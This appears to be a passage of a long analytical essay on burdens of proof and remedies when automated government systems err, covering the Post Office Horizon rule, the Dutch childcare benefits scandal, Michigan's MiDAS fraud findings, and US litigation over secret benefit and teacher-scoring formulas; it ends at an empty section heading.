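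Another option is to require disclosure of known faults. Marshall and a group of computer scientists and lawyers proposed this to the Ministry of Justice in 2020. The party relying on a system would first hand over its error logs, its record of changes and evidence of how it managed the software. That party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence only if these records raised real doubts. Under this plan, Misra would not have had to show that the system was faulty before she could see its records. The plan would also answer Baroness Kidron's question to ministers in March 2026 about how people could make their case without proper access to the system (debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament).

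The New Law Journal reports that the ministry attributes the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. The ministry also cautions that new evidence rules would not remedy intentional concealment, according to Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*. This is a serious objection, and the Court of Appeal's reasoning supports it, since it rested on failures of investigation and disclosure. Prosecutors already had a general duty to disclose material that could help the defence. A specific duty would still be harder to evade, because if the rules require an error log, a judge can notice that the prosecution has not produced it, even when the defendant has never heard of such a document and could not easily notice that it was missing.

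A third approach is to set tougher requirements for more complex systems. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) propose three tiers of these requirements in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*. They regard both section 69 and the presumption as outdated, because police and prosecutors now use generative AI to draft witness statements and software that outputs probabilities, such as tools that identify suspects from biometric data. They argue that the law has to deal with uncertain results from these tools as well as malfunctions.

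The ministry's call for evidence draws a simpler line. It would reform the rule for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detection software, but not for evidence that a device records, such as emails and photographs. It counts breathalyser readings and reports of data extracted from phones as recorded, although both depend on software that processes raw data and can make errors. Tiers would handle such cases better, but somebody would have to decide which tier a system belongs to. Horizon's risks came largely from the network that moved transactions between branches and central computers, so anyone who considered only its sums could have judged it simple.

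### Cost, delay and the state of reform

Prosecutors rely on computer evidence in fraud cases, rape cases and huge numbers of driving cases. The Ministry of Justice (2025) warned that badly designed reform could "delay or derail" prosecutions. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, a group of judges and lawyers that writes the rules of criminal procedure, shares the concern. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working correctly.

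In March, Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime supporter of the subpostmasters, had already told the Lords how other countries treat digital evidence. According to a letter the minister had sent him, France requires such evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India requires authentication under a strict statutory process. He said the courts in those countries continue to function. The comparison shows that stricter rules are workable, but not whether they catch faulty systems.

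Citron's point about spreading the cost of examining software over many cases applies here. A £200,000 reliability report on Horizon would have come to about £220 for each of 900 prosecutions, though updates and disputes about particular branches would add to that figure. Cost is a stronger objection in a fraud case that draws on the records of a dozen banks, each with its own software. A duty that applied only to systems at the centre of a disputed case would avoid most of that expense.

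The ministry closed its call for evidence on 15 April 2025 and promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Westminster Brief records that eleven months later the opposition asked in the Lords what had happened to it, and said that the need to remove the presumption was now clear. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment that day after accepting an offer to deal with the problem through court rules and guidance for prosecutors. Arbuthnot accepted this but said it left an "absurdity" in place, because courts would keep treating computer evidence as reliable.

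The rule committee approved draft rules on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. The rules would promote compliance with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One sets conditions for using business records as evidence. The other applies when a machine's output depends on information a person entered, and requires a party to prove that the information was accurate. Neither section requires proof that the software itself worked, so the draft rules would have done little to help Misra.

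Court rules may also be the wrong way to abolish the presumption that computers are reliable. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record its view that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs admissibility. The presumption is also common law, which suggests that only Parliament or the higher courts can abolish it. The Committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, contained nothing on computer evidence.

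Keir Starmer's government, which launched the call for evidence, left office in 2026. In September the Ministry of Justice still listed the call as closed, without an outcome or the promised summary. Sarah Sackman, the minister who launched it, was still at the ministry in October, when it published *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) partly in her name. The presumption remains in force, so a defendant in Misra's position would still have to produce evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that the computer was right.

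## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, 2005 to 2026

The figures used against Dutch parents were often right, unlike many of those that courts relied on to convict people in the Post Office cases. In such cases, a parent had failed to pay, or could not document, a few hundred euros of childcare costs. The tax authorities then demanded the whole year's benefit back, and from 2011 to 2019 the highest court for these disputes accepted that the law required this. Other parents had made no mistake but could not satisfy officials who had already stopped their payments.

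### How a €500 gap became a €9,000 debt

Childcare benefit, in the form introduced in 2005, covers part of what parents pay a registered nursery or childminder. Parents estimate their income and hours of care, and the benefits office, which was then part of the tax administration, pays them monthly advances. After the year ends, the office calculates the final entitlement and recovers any excess. Blokker notes in *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal, and the Importance of Legal Mobilization* that the amount changes with a parent's income. Even an honest estimate could therefore leave a parent in debt.

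When asked, a parent had to prove that she had a valid contract, what the care had cost and that she had paid for it, including her own share. Putting this burden on her was not unreasonable, since she had the contract and the bank statements. The harm came from the consequences of proving most but not all of the costs.

The official gazette, the Staatscourant (2019), gives an example. A provider invoices €10,000 for a year of care. The parent receives €9,000 in advances, leaving her to pay €1,000 herself, but she pays the provider only €9,500. Under the "all or nothing" approach that the office followed until October 2019, she was entitled to no benefit for that year and had to repay the full €9,000, or 18 times the missing €500. Under the new rule, the office bases the benefit on the €9,500 she paid. She is entitled to 90% of that, or €8,550, so she repays €450.

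The same applied to a parent who had paid everything but could not prove the last €500, perhaps because she had paid the childminder in cash. Even if the office let her repay the €9,000 in its standard 24 monthly instalments, she had to pay €375 a month, whatever she earned.

### What the computers did and what people did

Accounts of the scandal often run together five things that worked quite differently.

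| Element | Effect | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Selected applications for checking | Software scored them and officials examined the high scores |
| Use of nationality | Drew more scrutiny to people without Dutch nationality | Staff made it an input to the model and also searched by it |
| Fraud blacklist | Kept suspicions on file | Staff entered them |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | Barred personal payment plans | Officials, often without examining the case |
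| Full repayment | Turned a small gap into a large debt | The benefits office and the courts, through their reading of the law |

In 2013 the benefits office introduced the risk model, a self-learning system that scored applications by how closely they resembled earlier ones that officials had judged incorrect. Blokker lists the distance between home and nursery, and a foreign background, among the model's indicators. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no explanation of the score. Officials, rather than the model, decided whether anyone had to repay. But an official who knew only that a file was risky had to look for a fault, and under the all-or-nothing approach even a small fault was enough to require repayment.

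In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the office had broken the law by keeping records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, using nationality as an indicator in the risk model, and searching by nationality when it suspected organised fraud. The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over the blacklist, a database called the Fraud Signalling Facility. The tax administration had used it to record suspicions about some 270,000 people, including unconfirmed tips. The authority found six violations, including the lack of a legal basis for the list and inaccurate entries. People did not know they were on the list, so they could not contest their entries.

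After the office had demanded money back from a parent, a label of intent or gross negligence could block a personal repayment plan or an out-of-court debt settlement, according to the Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie bij hersteloperatie* (2026). Officials should have established what each parent had known or intended, but they often inferred guilt from the debt itself.

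Many of the worst-affected parents came under suspicion without the model. In 2013, after press reports about Bulgarians fraudulently claiming Dutch benefits, the tax administration set up a team to pursue nurseries and childminding agencies that it thought were helping parents cheat. When the team suspected an agency, it treated the agency's customers as suspects too. In 2014 the office stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, before examining their individual cases.

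The courts accepted full repayment two years before the office began using the model, which counts against the tax scholars Hadwick and Lan's description of the scandal, cited by Blokker, as a "textbook example of failed algorithmic governance". The legal reading determined how large the debts were. If a fair lottery had picked 100 parents, each with the €500 gap in the gazette's example, the office would have demanded €900,000 under the old approach and €45,000 under the new one.

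The model and the nationality searches affected who faced that rule by directing checks towards families with foreign roots. A fair lottery would have spread the checks evenly. The algorithm was a cause of the discrimination, but it is a much weaker explanation of the ruinous debts. Blokker also connects the scandal with SyRI, a data-linking system that a court in The Hague struck down in 2020, but SyRI was a separate programme.

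### Why the courts accepted it

A parent could appeal to a district court and then to the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State), whose decision was final. The Council later acknowledged, in a review of its own role, that the division had accepted the all-or-nothing approach from 2011 to October 2019.

The division read the law as leaving no choice. The benefit depended on the costs a parent had paid, so a parent who could not prove all of them had not shown that she was entitled to it. A general statute on benefits then required her to repay the whole overpayment. Dutch judges can normally consider whether a decision does harm out of proportion to its purpose, but the division read the law to mean that Parliament had already settled that question.

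Human rights arguments did not help parents either. In a July 2018 case, the division held that making a woman repay advances for her two daughters' after-school care did not interfere with her right to family life (annotated in Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik, 2019).

The Council thought it was following the legislature, but these rulings also discouraged officials from softening the practice. In late 2012 the finance ministry discussed limiting what it recovered to the parent's unpaid share. That December the Council ruled against a parent, and the ministry, believing it was following the court, decided to keep demanding the full amount. It reconsidered the idea two years later, but talks between ministries led to no change. In 2019 officials were still citing a Council ruling from that April as a reason not to look for more leeway in the law.

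In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the office, advised that it had wronged the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the advice. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation that year. Judges heard appeals one at a time and relied on the files the office gave them, which were sometimes incomplete.

The division changed its position in two rulings on 23 October 2019. In the first, it held that a parent who could prove only part of her costs should keep a corresponding part of the benefit. In the second, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) annotated, it required the office to weigh the parent's interests before recovering money. The division explained that the many cases over the years had shown how serious and widespread the financial consequences were.

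Van Ettekoven, who chaired the division, attributes its 2011 position to the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time, but says that the division stayed in a "strict groove" for too long and could have helped to correct the system earlier. The division adopted the milder reading in 2019 without waiting for Parliament to rewrite the law, which weakens his defence of the 2011 position.

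### The inquiries and a presumption of discrimination

A parliamentary committee made the same criticism more sharply in December 2020, in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, officials, Parliament and the administrative courts. It said the courts had for years helped sustain a harsh practice that the law did not require. The government resigned the following month. Groen, Huisman and Jak count the report and the courts' reviews of their own conduct among the factors that mattered to the shift in Dutch case law.

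A second committee, with more time and wider powers, examined how the Dutch state had pursued fraud across several kinds of benefits. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), concluded that all three branches of the state had failed to protect people and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

Neither committee could tell an individual parent whether the office had discriminated against her. A parent could hardly prove it herself, since she had never seen the risk model or the reasons for selecting her file. Dutch equality law deals with this by dividing the burden of proof. The person complaining must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that it did not discriminate.

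The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives non-binding rulings on discrimination complaints, made the first step much easier. In 2022 it published a study of the office's methods and of statistics on the parents the office had checked, and concluded that the pattern was enough to presume discrimination against parents of foreign origin. Parents who complained could rely on the study instead of assembling such evidence themselves. The Institute then applied the presumption to individual complaints and found discrimination where the office could not show that it had treated the parent properly.

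The office could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that it had picked a parent at random or had a good reason unrelated to her origin. An agency that keeps no record of why it selected someone will struggle to do so. In the Post Office cases, by contrast, the English presumption about computers favoured the party that held the records.

### What victims have to show

About 69,600 parents had asked for compensation when registration closed at the end of 2023. The recovery agency paid at least €30,000 to everyone it recognised as a victim. The agency finished its assessments at the end of 2025, and the average payment to a recognised parent was €40,400, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. About 60% had received only the minimum, ministers told the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026). These figures imply an average of about €56,000 for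 the other 40%.

The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) describes how assessors decided whether the office had been biased against a parent. They considered five signs:

- The office had stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- It had asked for too many documents.
- It had put the parent through a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It had noticed that information was missing but had not asked for it.
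- It had refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

The parent's own account carried the most weight. If the office had stopped her benefit years earlier because she had not replied to its letters, but could not show that it had sent any, this could count as stopping the benefit without an individual assessment. The lack of records therefore helped her to obtain compensation.

This generosity is now in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. The reporting also suggested this had delayed help for the real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If the number is right, the minimum payments to these parents alone come to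 €600 million, about 5% of the €11.3 billion the government had budgeted by March.

Palmen, the lawyer whose advice the office ignored in 2017, is now the state secretary responsible for the compensation. She called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the mailing records show only that the office sent a standard letter, not whether or how the parent replied. The agency would have to reassess every parent to find out who would no longer qualify, and she refused to do this because it would cause delay and distress.

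Her argument about the records is sound as far as it goes, because an office can send a letter and still treat someone unfairly. Equally, a missing record does not prove unfair treatment. The scheme's designers had to choose between paying some people who were not victims and turning away some who were. But the ministry does use the mailing records in objections, appeals and civil cases, so the same records can count against a parent who is still fighting a refusal, while a parent the agency has already recognised keeps her money.

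Parents whose losses exceed the first payment can claim additional damages, and the standard depends on the route they choose. At first a committee assessed each loss in detail, which would have taken another ten to twenty years to finish. In January 2025 a commission under Van Dam recommended two simpler routes with a shared list of flat-rate amounts, and the government adopted the plan, according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house. On one route, SGH, a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up, helps parents tell their story and works out an amount. On the other, parents list their losses themselves through the government's online service, MijnHerstel.

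Suppose a mother lost her job. On either flat-rate route, she has to make it plausible that she lost it after her problems with the benefits office began. Her account may be enough, with supporting documents on some points, and the state then accepts that the two are connected, according to ministerial answers on 1848.nl. Parents with larger losses can ask for an individual calculation instead. According to the ministry's letter, parents on this route must make it plausible that the benefits problems caused the loss, and must also substantiate the amount.

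Under the lower standard, people will sometimes receive compensation for misfortunes that would have happened anyway. But demanding proof of the cause years later would favour those who kept good records, and many of these parents got into trouble because they lacked documents.

The government also set a new default. Parents waiting for the old committee who had not chosen a new route by 1 September 2026 would in principle move to MijnHerstel, but could still switch to SGH. A parent who does not reply therefore stays in the process, whereas in 2014 she would have lost her benefit.

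### Delays and missing records in 2026

By 1 June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied for additional damages, and the ministry expected the total to reach about 26,000. MijnHerstel had dealt with just over 500 parents by early July, about 75 of whom had signed a settlement. SGH had roughly 7,250 requests outstanding.

Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that SGH was completing about 300 cases a month but needed at least 675. At 300 a month, the requests outstanding in July would take two years to complete, even if no new ones arrived. Four out of five parents choose SGH, although MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month and SGH takes about three times as long.

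The government wants to finish financial compensation by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that it would probably miss this deadline. Palmen did not want to postpone it, and told Parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that the total budget was by then approaching €12 billion and that thousands of objections were still waiting.

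Parents in the compensation scheme have a right to a timely decision, which Dutch law usually enforces by letting people claim penalty payments when an authority misses a deadline. The Council of State held in June 2026 that these payments no longer worked as an incentive to decide sooner in the scheme.

Some families have gone to the civil courts. On 25 November 2026 the District Court of The Hague held the state liable to the children of a mother from whom the office had recovered large sums over eight years, partly by deducting them from her other benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the court considered the family's severe hardship foreseeable and said the state should have taken the children's interests into account. The court called the case exceptional, so other children cannot automatically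 rely on the ruling, and it has yet to establish how much harm these children suffered.

On the same day, the Council of State ruled on a dispute about a missing record, much like the British case of the unlogged phone call. A woman believed the office had wrongly labelled her as acting with intent or gross negligence, a mistake that would entitle her to a separate payment. The office replied it had found no sign of the label in its systems. She said it had given her too little information to check this.

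The Council asked staff to demonstrate in court how they searched. It then ruled that the office must disclose the parts of the debt-collection file that bear on the question, such as papers showing that it refused a payment plan for another reason, but need not hand over the whole file. If the file contains nothing about a payment plan, the office cannot simply answer that there was no label. It must explain which systems it searched and how, and respond to what the parent has said about the missing information. The Council gave the office ten weeks to investigate the woman's case and decide again.

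## Michigan's fraud system and American rulings on secret formulas, 2013 to 2026

Michigan automated much more than the Dutch benefits office, which used software mainly to choose whom to check. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment system could flag a person, send her questions, find that she had committed fraud and take her wages without any official looking at the case. Over the same decade, people in Idaho, Arkansas, Texas and Wisconsin went to court over formulas they could not inspect. Most of these lawsuits ended in settlements, so judges often objected to a system without giving a final ruling on it.

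### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, followed what the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency called logic trees, which were fixed chains of if-then rules. Judge David Lawson described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. When no staff member stepped in, it had five steps:

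1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and what people had claimed.
2. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had opted for electronic letters received it in their online account and had 10 days to answer. People who had chosen paper had 14 days.
3. If she did not answer in time, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
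4. It issued notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment with interest, and then intercepted her tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

The difference between an overpayment and fraud is intent, and MiDAS had no way to establish it. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid someone but not why it thought she had lied. They also did not mention that she could appeal late if she had a good reason.

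MiDAS questioned people about periods long past, by which time they had little reason to check their accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped drawing benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and sent her an email alert. She did not answer. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left letters in the account unread because she was no longer claiming.

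Kristen Mendyk had chosen to receive notices by mail, but the agency sent them to an address where she no longer lived. In her case log, the findings against her are marked "batch", the label for an automatic step, with times between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She later conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake.

Replying on time did not always stop the agency from collecting. The agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested on time through its website. It intercepted his tax refund the following June, before reviewing the information he had sent. In September it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts his case along with that of Teddy Broe,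 who missed the agency's letters because they went to an online account he had stopped using. The agency rejected Broe's appeal as late, then reversed itself and repaid him.

Many of the discrepancies came from a method called income spreading. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and draws benefits for the other eight weeks. If her employer reports only the quarterly total, the agency spreads it evenly and assigns her $500 for every week. She then appears to have hidden $4,000 in wages during the eight weeks when she earned nothing. If she misses the agency's questionnaire, the agency finds that she committed fraud, based on her failure to respond and on wages she did not earn in those weeks.

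A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended income spreading for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. It proposed that MiDAS suggest a decision and an examiner review it, rather than full automation. An examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval.

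CSG also advised the agency to make its questionnaire clearer, for instance by saying that it concerned fraud and stating how much money was at stake. The new form did neither and dropped the old form's warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

The penalties also gave Michigan a financial interest in finding fraud, whereas the US Supreme Court had assumed in *Lavine* that a state gains nothing from wrongful denials. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year of the system's launch.

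### What the 93% covers

The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from the state's first review, in 2016. The state reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 fraud findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had handled the reviewed cases alone (Associated Press, 2017), so the rate does not apply to everyone MiDAS flagged.

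The state then reviewed the rest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed:

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

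These percentages imply about 44,100 reversals, or 70% of the total. The computer-only group is much larger than the one in the first review. If it includes all 22,427 cases from that review, the state reversed about 74% of the rest.

A reversal did not necessarily mean that the claimant owed nothing. In most of the reversed cases, the agency still believed the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to, but not that they had intended to commit fraud. The 93% therefore measures false fraud findings, and the share of people who had received the right amount was lower.

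The review also put the burden of proof back on the agency. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on cases with some staff involvement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), income spreading, a practice the US Department of Labor had disallowed, accounted for 72% of the reversals. The agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied week-by-week wages, and employers often did not. Some of those people may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency could not prove it. A state that accuses someone of fraud should lose when it cannot prove the accusation, but this means the reversal rate does not measure how many people were innocent.

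Staff involvement still left many false findings, and the state reversed 44% of the cases that went to an investigator. One likely reason is that staff used the same logic trees when they made fraud findings themselves. An official who applies the rule that silence means fraud will reach the same result as a computer that applies it. The gap between 44% and 85% may also partly reflect differences between the cases, because the agency did not refer cases at random.

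### Suing the agency

In the first lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several people accused of fraud asked a federal court to order changes to the agency's practices but did not seek damages (Associated Press, 2017). Under the settlement, the agency suspended collection on the automated findings and reviewed them. It also agreed to keep several changes it had made since it switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists these changes: sending fraud findings by post as well as email, obtaining wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and holding off collection while an appeal was pending. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had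 identified.

A similar dispute arose a few years later despite the promise about collection. More than 23,000 people said the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had wrongly asked them to repay pandemic-era benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals, according to the agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025). The average settlement award was just over $1,400. A judge approved the settlement in May 2025 and ended an order that had paused collection, according to the agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

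Bauserman sued for damages in September 2015, on behalf of everyone in his position. He claimed that the state had violated the due process clause of Michigan's constitution, which has no provision on damages. The state argued that people already had a remedy, because they could appeal a fraud finding under the unemployment statute. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for Bauserman, four to three.

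Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote for the majority that a right without a remedy is not really a right. People can therefore sue the state for damages when it violates the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. She held that the appeals process was not adequate here because Bauserman was complaining that the state had taken his property without due process, not disputing how much benefit he should have received.

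Justice David Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature may create a right to sue for damages. He also thought the majority's test gave lawmakers little guidance, since a remedy would be adequate only if it resembled the one the court would have chosen. But if the legislature could prevent damages by doing nothing, the agency would have had to return only what it wrongly took, however long someone had gone without the money.

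The court was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it assumed the allegations were true. The parties settled for $20 million three months later, and no court held a trial on whether MiDAS had violated Michigan's constitution.

The same court's 2019 ruling in the case had also limited who could share the money. It held that people had to file a claim within six months of the day the state first took their property. People whose first loss came before 9 March 2015 were therefore too late, although MiDAS had been running since October 2013. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206 of them (39%) filed claims. Those who filed were a small fraction of the 49,910 people whose cases the state reviewed.

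The settlement comes to about $6,200 per claimant before legal fees. The claimants' lawyer, Michael Pitt, told Bridge Michigan (2024) that everyone in the class would recover more than they had lost, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation would receive additional money. The settlement therefore worked well for people who filed a claim in time, but like the original fraud findings, it depended on people responding to a notice.

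### Suing officials and contractors

Cahoo and four others sued in federal court in 2017, bringing twelve claims against nineteen agency staff and three contractors: CSG, FAST Enterprises (which built most of MiDAS), and the software company SAS. By 2020 only the claim that the defendants had violated due process remained. That August, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed SAS from the case for lack of jurisdiction (*Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, 2020).

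The two remaining contractors blamed the agency, which had written the logic trees and controlled policy. FAST also argued that it could not be liable because MiDAS was not a person. The federal Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit had already answered that argument in 2019, when it wrote that "MiDAS did not create itself".

In March 2021 Judge Lawson refused to dismiss the claims against either company, in a second ruling called *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. He reasoned that a contractor can be liable for harm it could foresee, even if a state agency makes the final decision. CSG had recommended income spreading and helped write a specification that required the system to issue decisions automatically when people did not reply. FAST had agreed that its letter templates would meet legal requirements on delivery.

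FAST also said it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith at a time when no law prohibited automated decisions. Lawson rejected this defence too. Michigan law required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts, and he held that software could not be such a representative. *Goldberg* had also established, long before, that people were entitled to notice and a hearing.

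The agency's officials fared better because of qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit had let the claims against them proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS cut off benefits with no notice or hearing, much as New York had done in *Goldberg*. But the evidence showed that the four people still in the case had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them. The agency had sent them notices and given them 30 days to protest, and it took their money only months or years later.

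In June 2023, the Sixth Circuit granted the officials immunity (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The court found no earlier case that would have warned them that notices like these were inadequate. It expressly declined to decide whether the notices violated the Constitution.

This leaves a gap for people in the same position, because if a court grants immunity on the ground that a question is new and does not answer it, the next official can claim immunity on the same ground. The decision also treated the notices as protection because they were sent, which does little for someone like Mendyk, whose letters went to an old address. It is fair to argue that officials should not have to pay personally for failing to predict how a court will apply a flexible test such as the one in *Mathews*, but this is a better argument for making the agency pay, as Bauserman's case did, than for leaving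 the harm uncompensated.

The trial court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had accused. The case ended when the four plaintiffs settled with FAST and CSG for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies said they would have won at trial. No jury decided whether a contractor that builds an unfair system for a state is liable for the harm.

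### Idaho's disability budgets

The logic trees were crude, but anyone who obtained them could understand them. Other cases concerned formulas that the government or its supplier wanted to keep secret.

Idaho uses Medicaid money to help adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. Staff assess what each person needs, and a formula turns the assessment into an annual budget. In 2011 many people's budgets fell sharply. The notices gave the new amount without explaining the reduction, and when the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked to see the formula, the state called it a trade secret.

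In the resulting case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the federal district court first issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects people while a case continues. The Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2015 because the notices were inadequate. By then the state had been required to disclose the formula, and the plaintiffs' experts could examine how it worked. The state had discarded about two thirds of the records it had gathered to build the formula because they contained mistakes or made no sense. In March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled on summary judgment, without a trial, that the budget system violated due process. He ordered the state to improve the formula and test it regularly, explain its decisions better, and ensure that people had someone suitable to help them challenge a budget. In January 2017 the court approved a settlement for about 4,000 people, under which the state agreed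 to develop a replacement.

Someone who received a budget notice could have disputed whether she needed help with bathing, but even a perfect explanation of her own result would not have shown her that most of the data behind the formula was unusable. Finding that fault required disclosure and expert analysis, and the correction then applied to everyone.

### Arkansas's care hours

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help a disabled person on Medicaid could have at home. After that, a nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but an algorithm used the answers to sort the person into a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed and eating, had her weekly hours cut from 56 to 32, and the nurse could not tell her why. Later in 2016, a federal judge faulted the state's notices for not explaining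 such cuts.

Legal Aid of Arkansas brought a separate case in state court, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Its lawyers questioned the people responsible for the algorithm and found that the software mishandled certain conditions, including diabetes and cerebral palsy. The software had calculated the wrong number of hours for hundreds of people. Dobbs could not have found a coding error like this by checking her questionnaire answers, because they were right.

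The court instead ruled that the department had failed in its duty to consult the public before changing a rule, because its public notice had not mentioned that it intended to replace nurses' discretion with this algorithm. Judge Wendell Griffen issued a temporary order in 2017, which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that November. In May 2018 he permanently barred the state from using the algorithm under the defective rule, and when the state tried to bring it back through an emergency rule, he blocked that too.

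The advantage of requiring public rule-making is that nobody needs to prove an individual error, because the whole system is invalid if the state skipped the procedure. But an agency can meet the requirement by publishing a bad formula and reading the objections. Arkansas moved to a different assessment system in 2019, and the ruling did not require the new one to be accurate.

### Houston's teacher scores

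The Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with those of other pupils in Texas. SAS calculated the scores with proprietary software called EVAAS. The district used the scores in decisions about pay and dismissal. The Houston Federation of Teachers and several teachers sued in 2014.

The teachers received their scores and general information about the method, but not the source code or enough data to repeat the calculation. Their expert had more access under a confidentiality order but still could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check them. It also told teachers it would not promptly correct a mistake, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

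In May 2017 Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them fair procedures. He rejected their argument that the scores were too irrational to use, and their claim of unequal treatment. Smith accepted that SAS was entitled to its trade secrets, but reasoned that if an employer cannot give people due process while keeping an algorithm secret, a court should strike down the employer's policy rather than order disclosure.

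Under Smith's approach, a court does not have to choose between ordering disclosure, which may damage a company that did nothing wrong, and refusing it, which leaves people unable to defend themselves. Instead, if the public body wants to use a method to dismiss people, it must choose one that they can check.

The district settled in October 2017, before any trial. It agreed not to use such scores to dismiss a teacher who could not verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs. The ruling had decided only that a judge or jury could find in the teachers' favour, so it is weaker authority than the Idaho judgment.

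### The secret score that a court allowed

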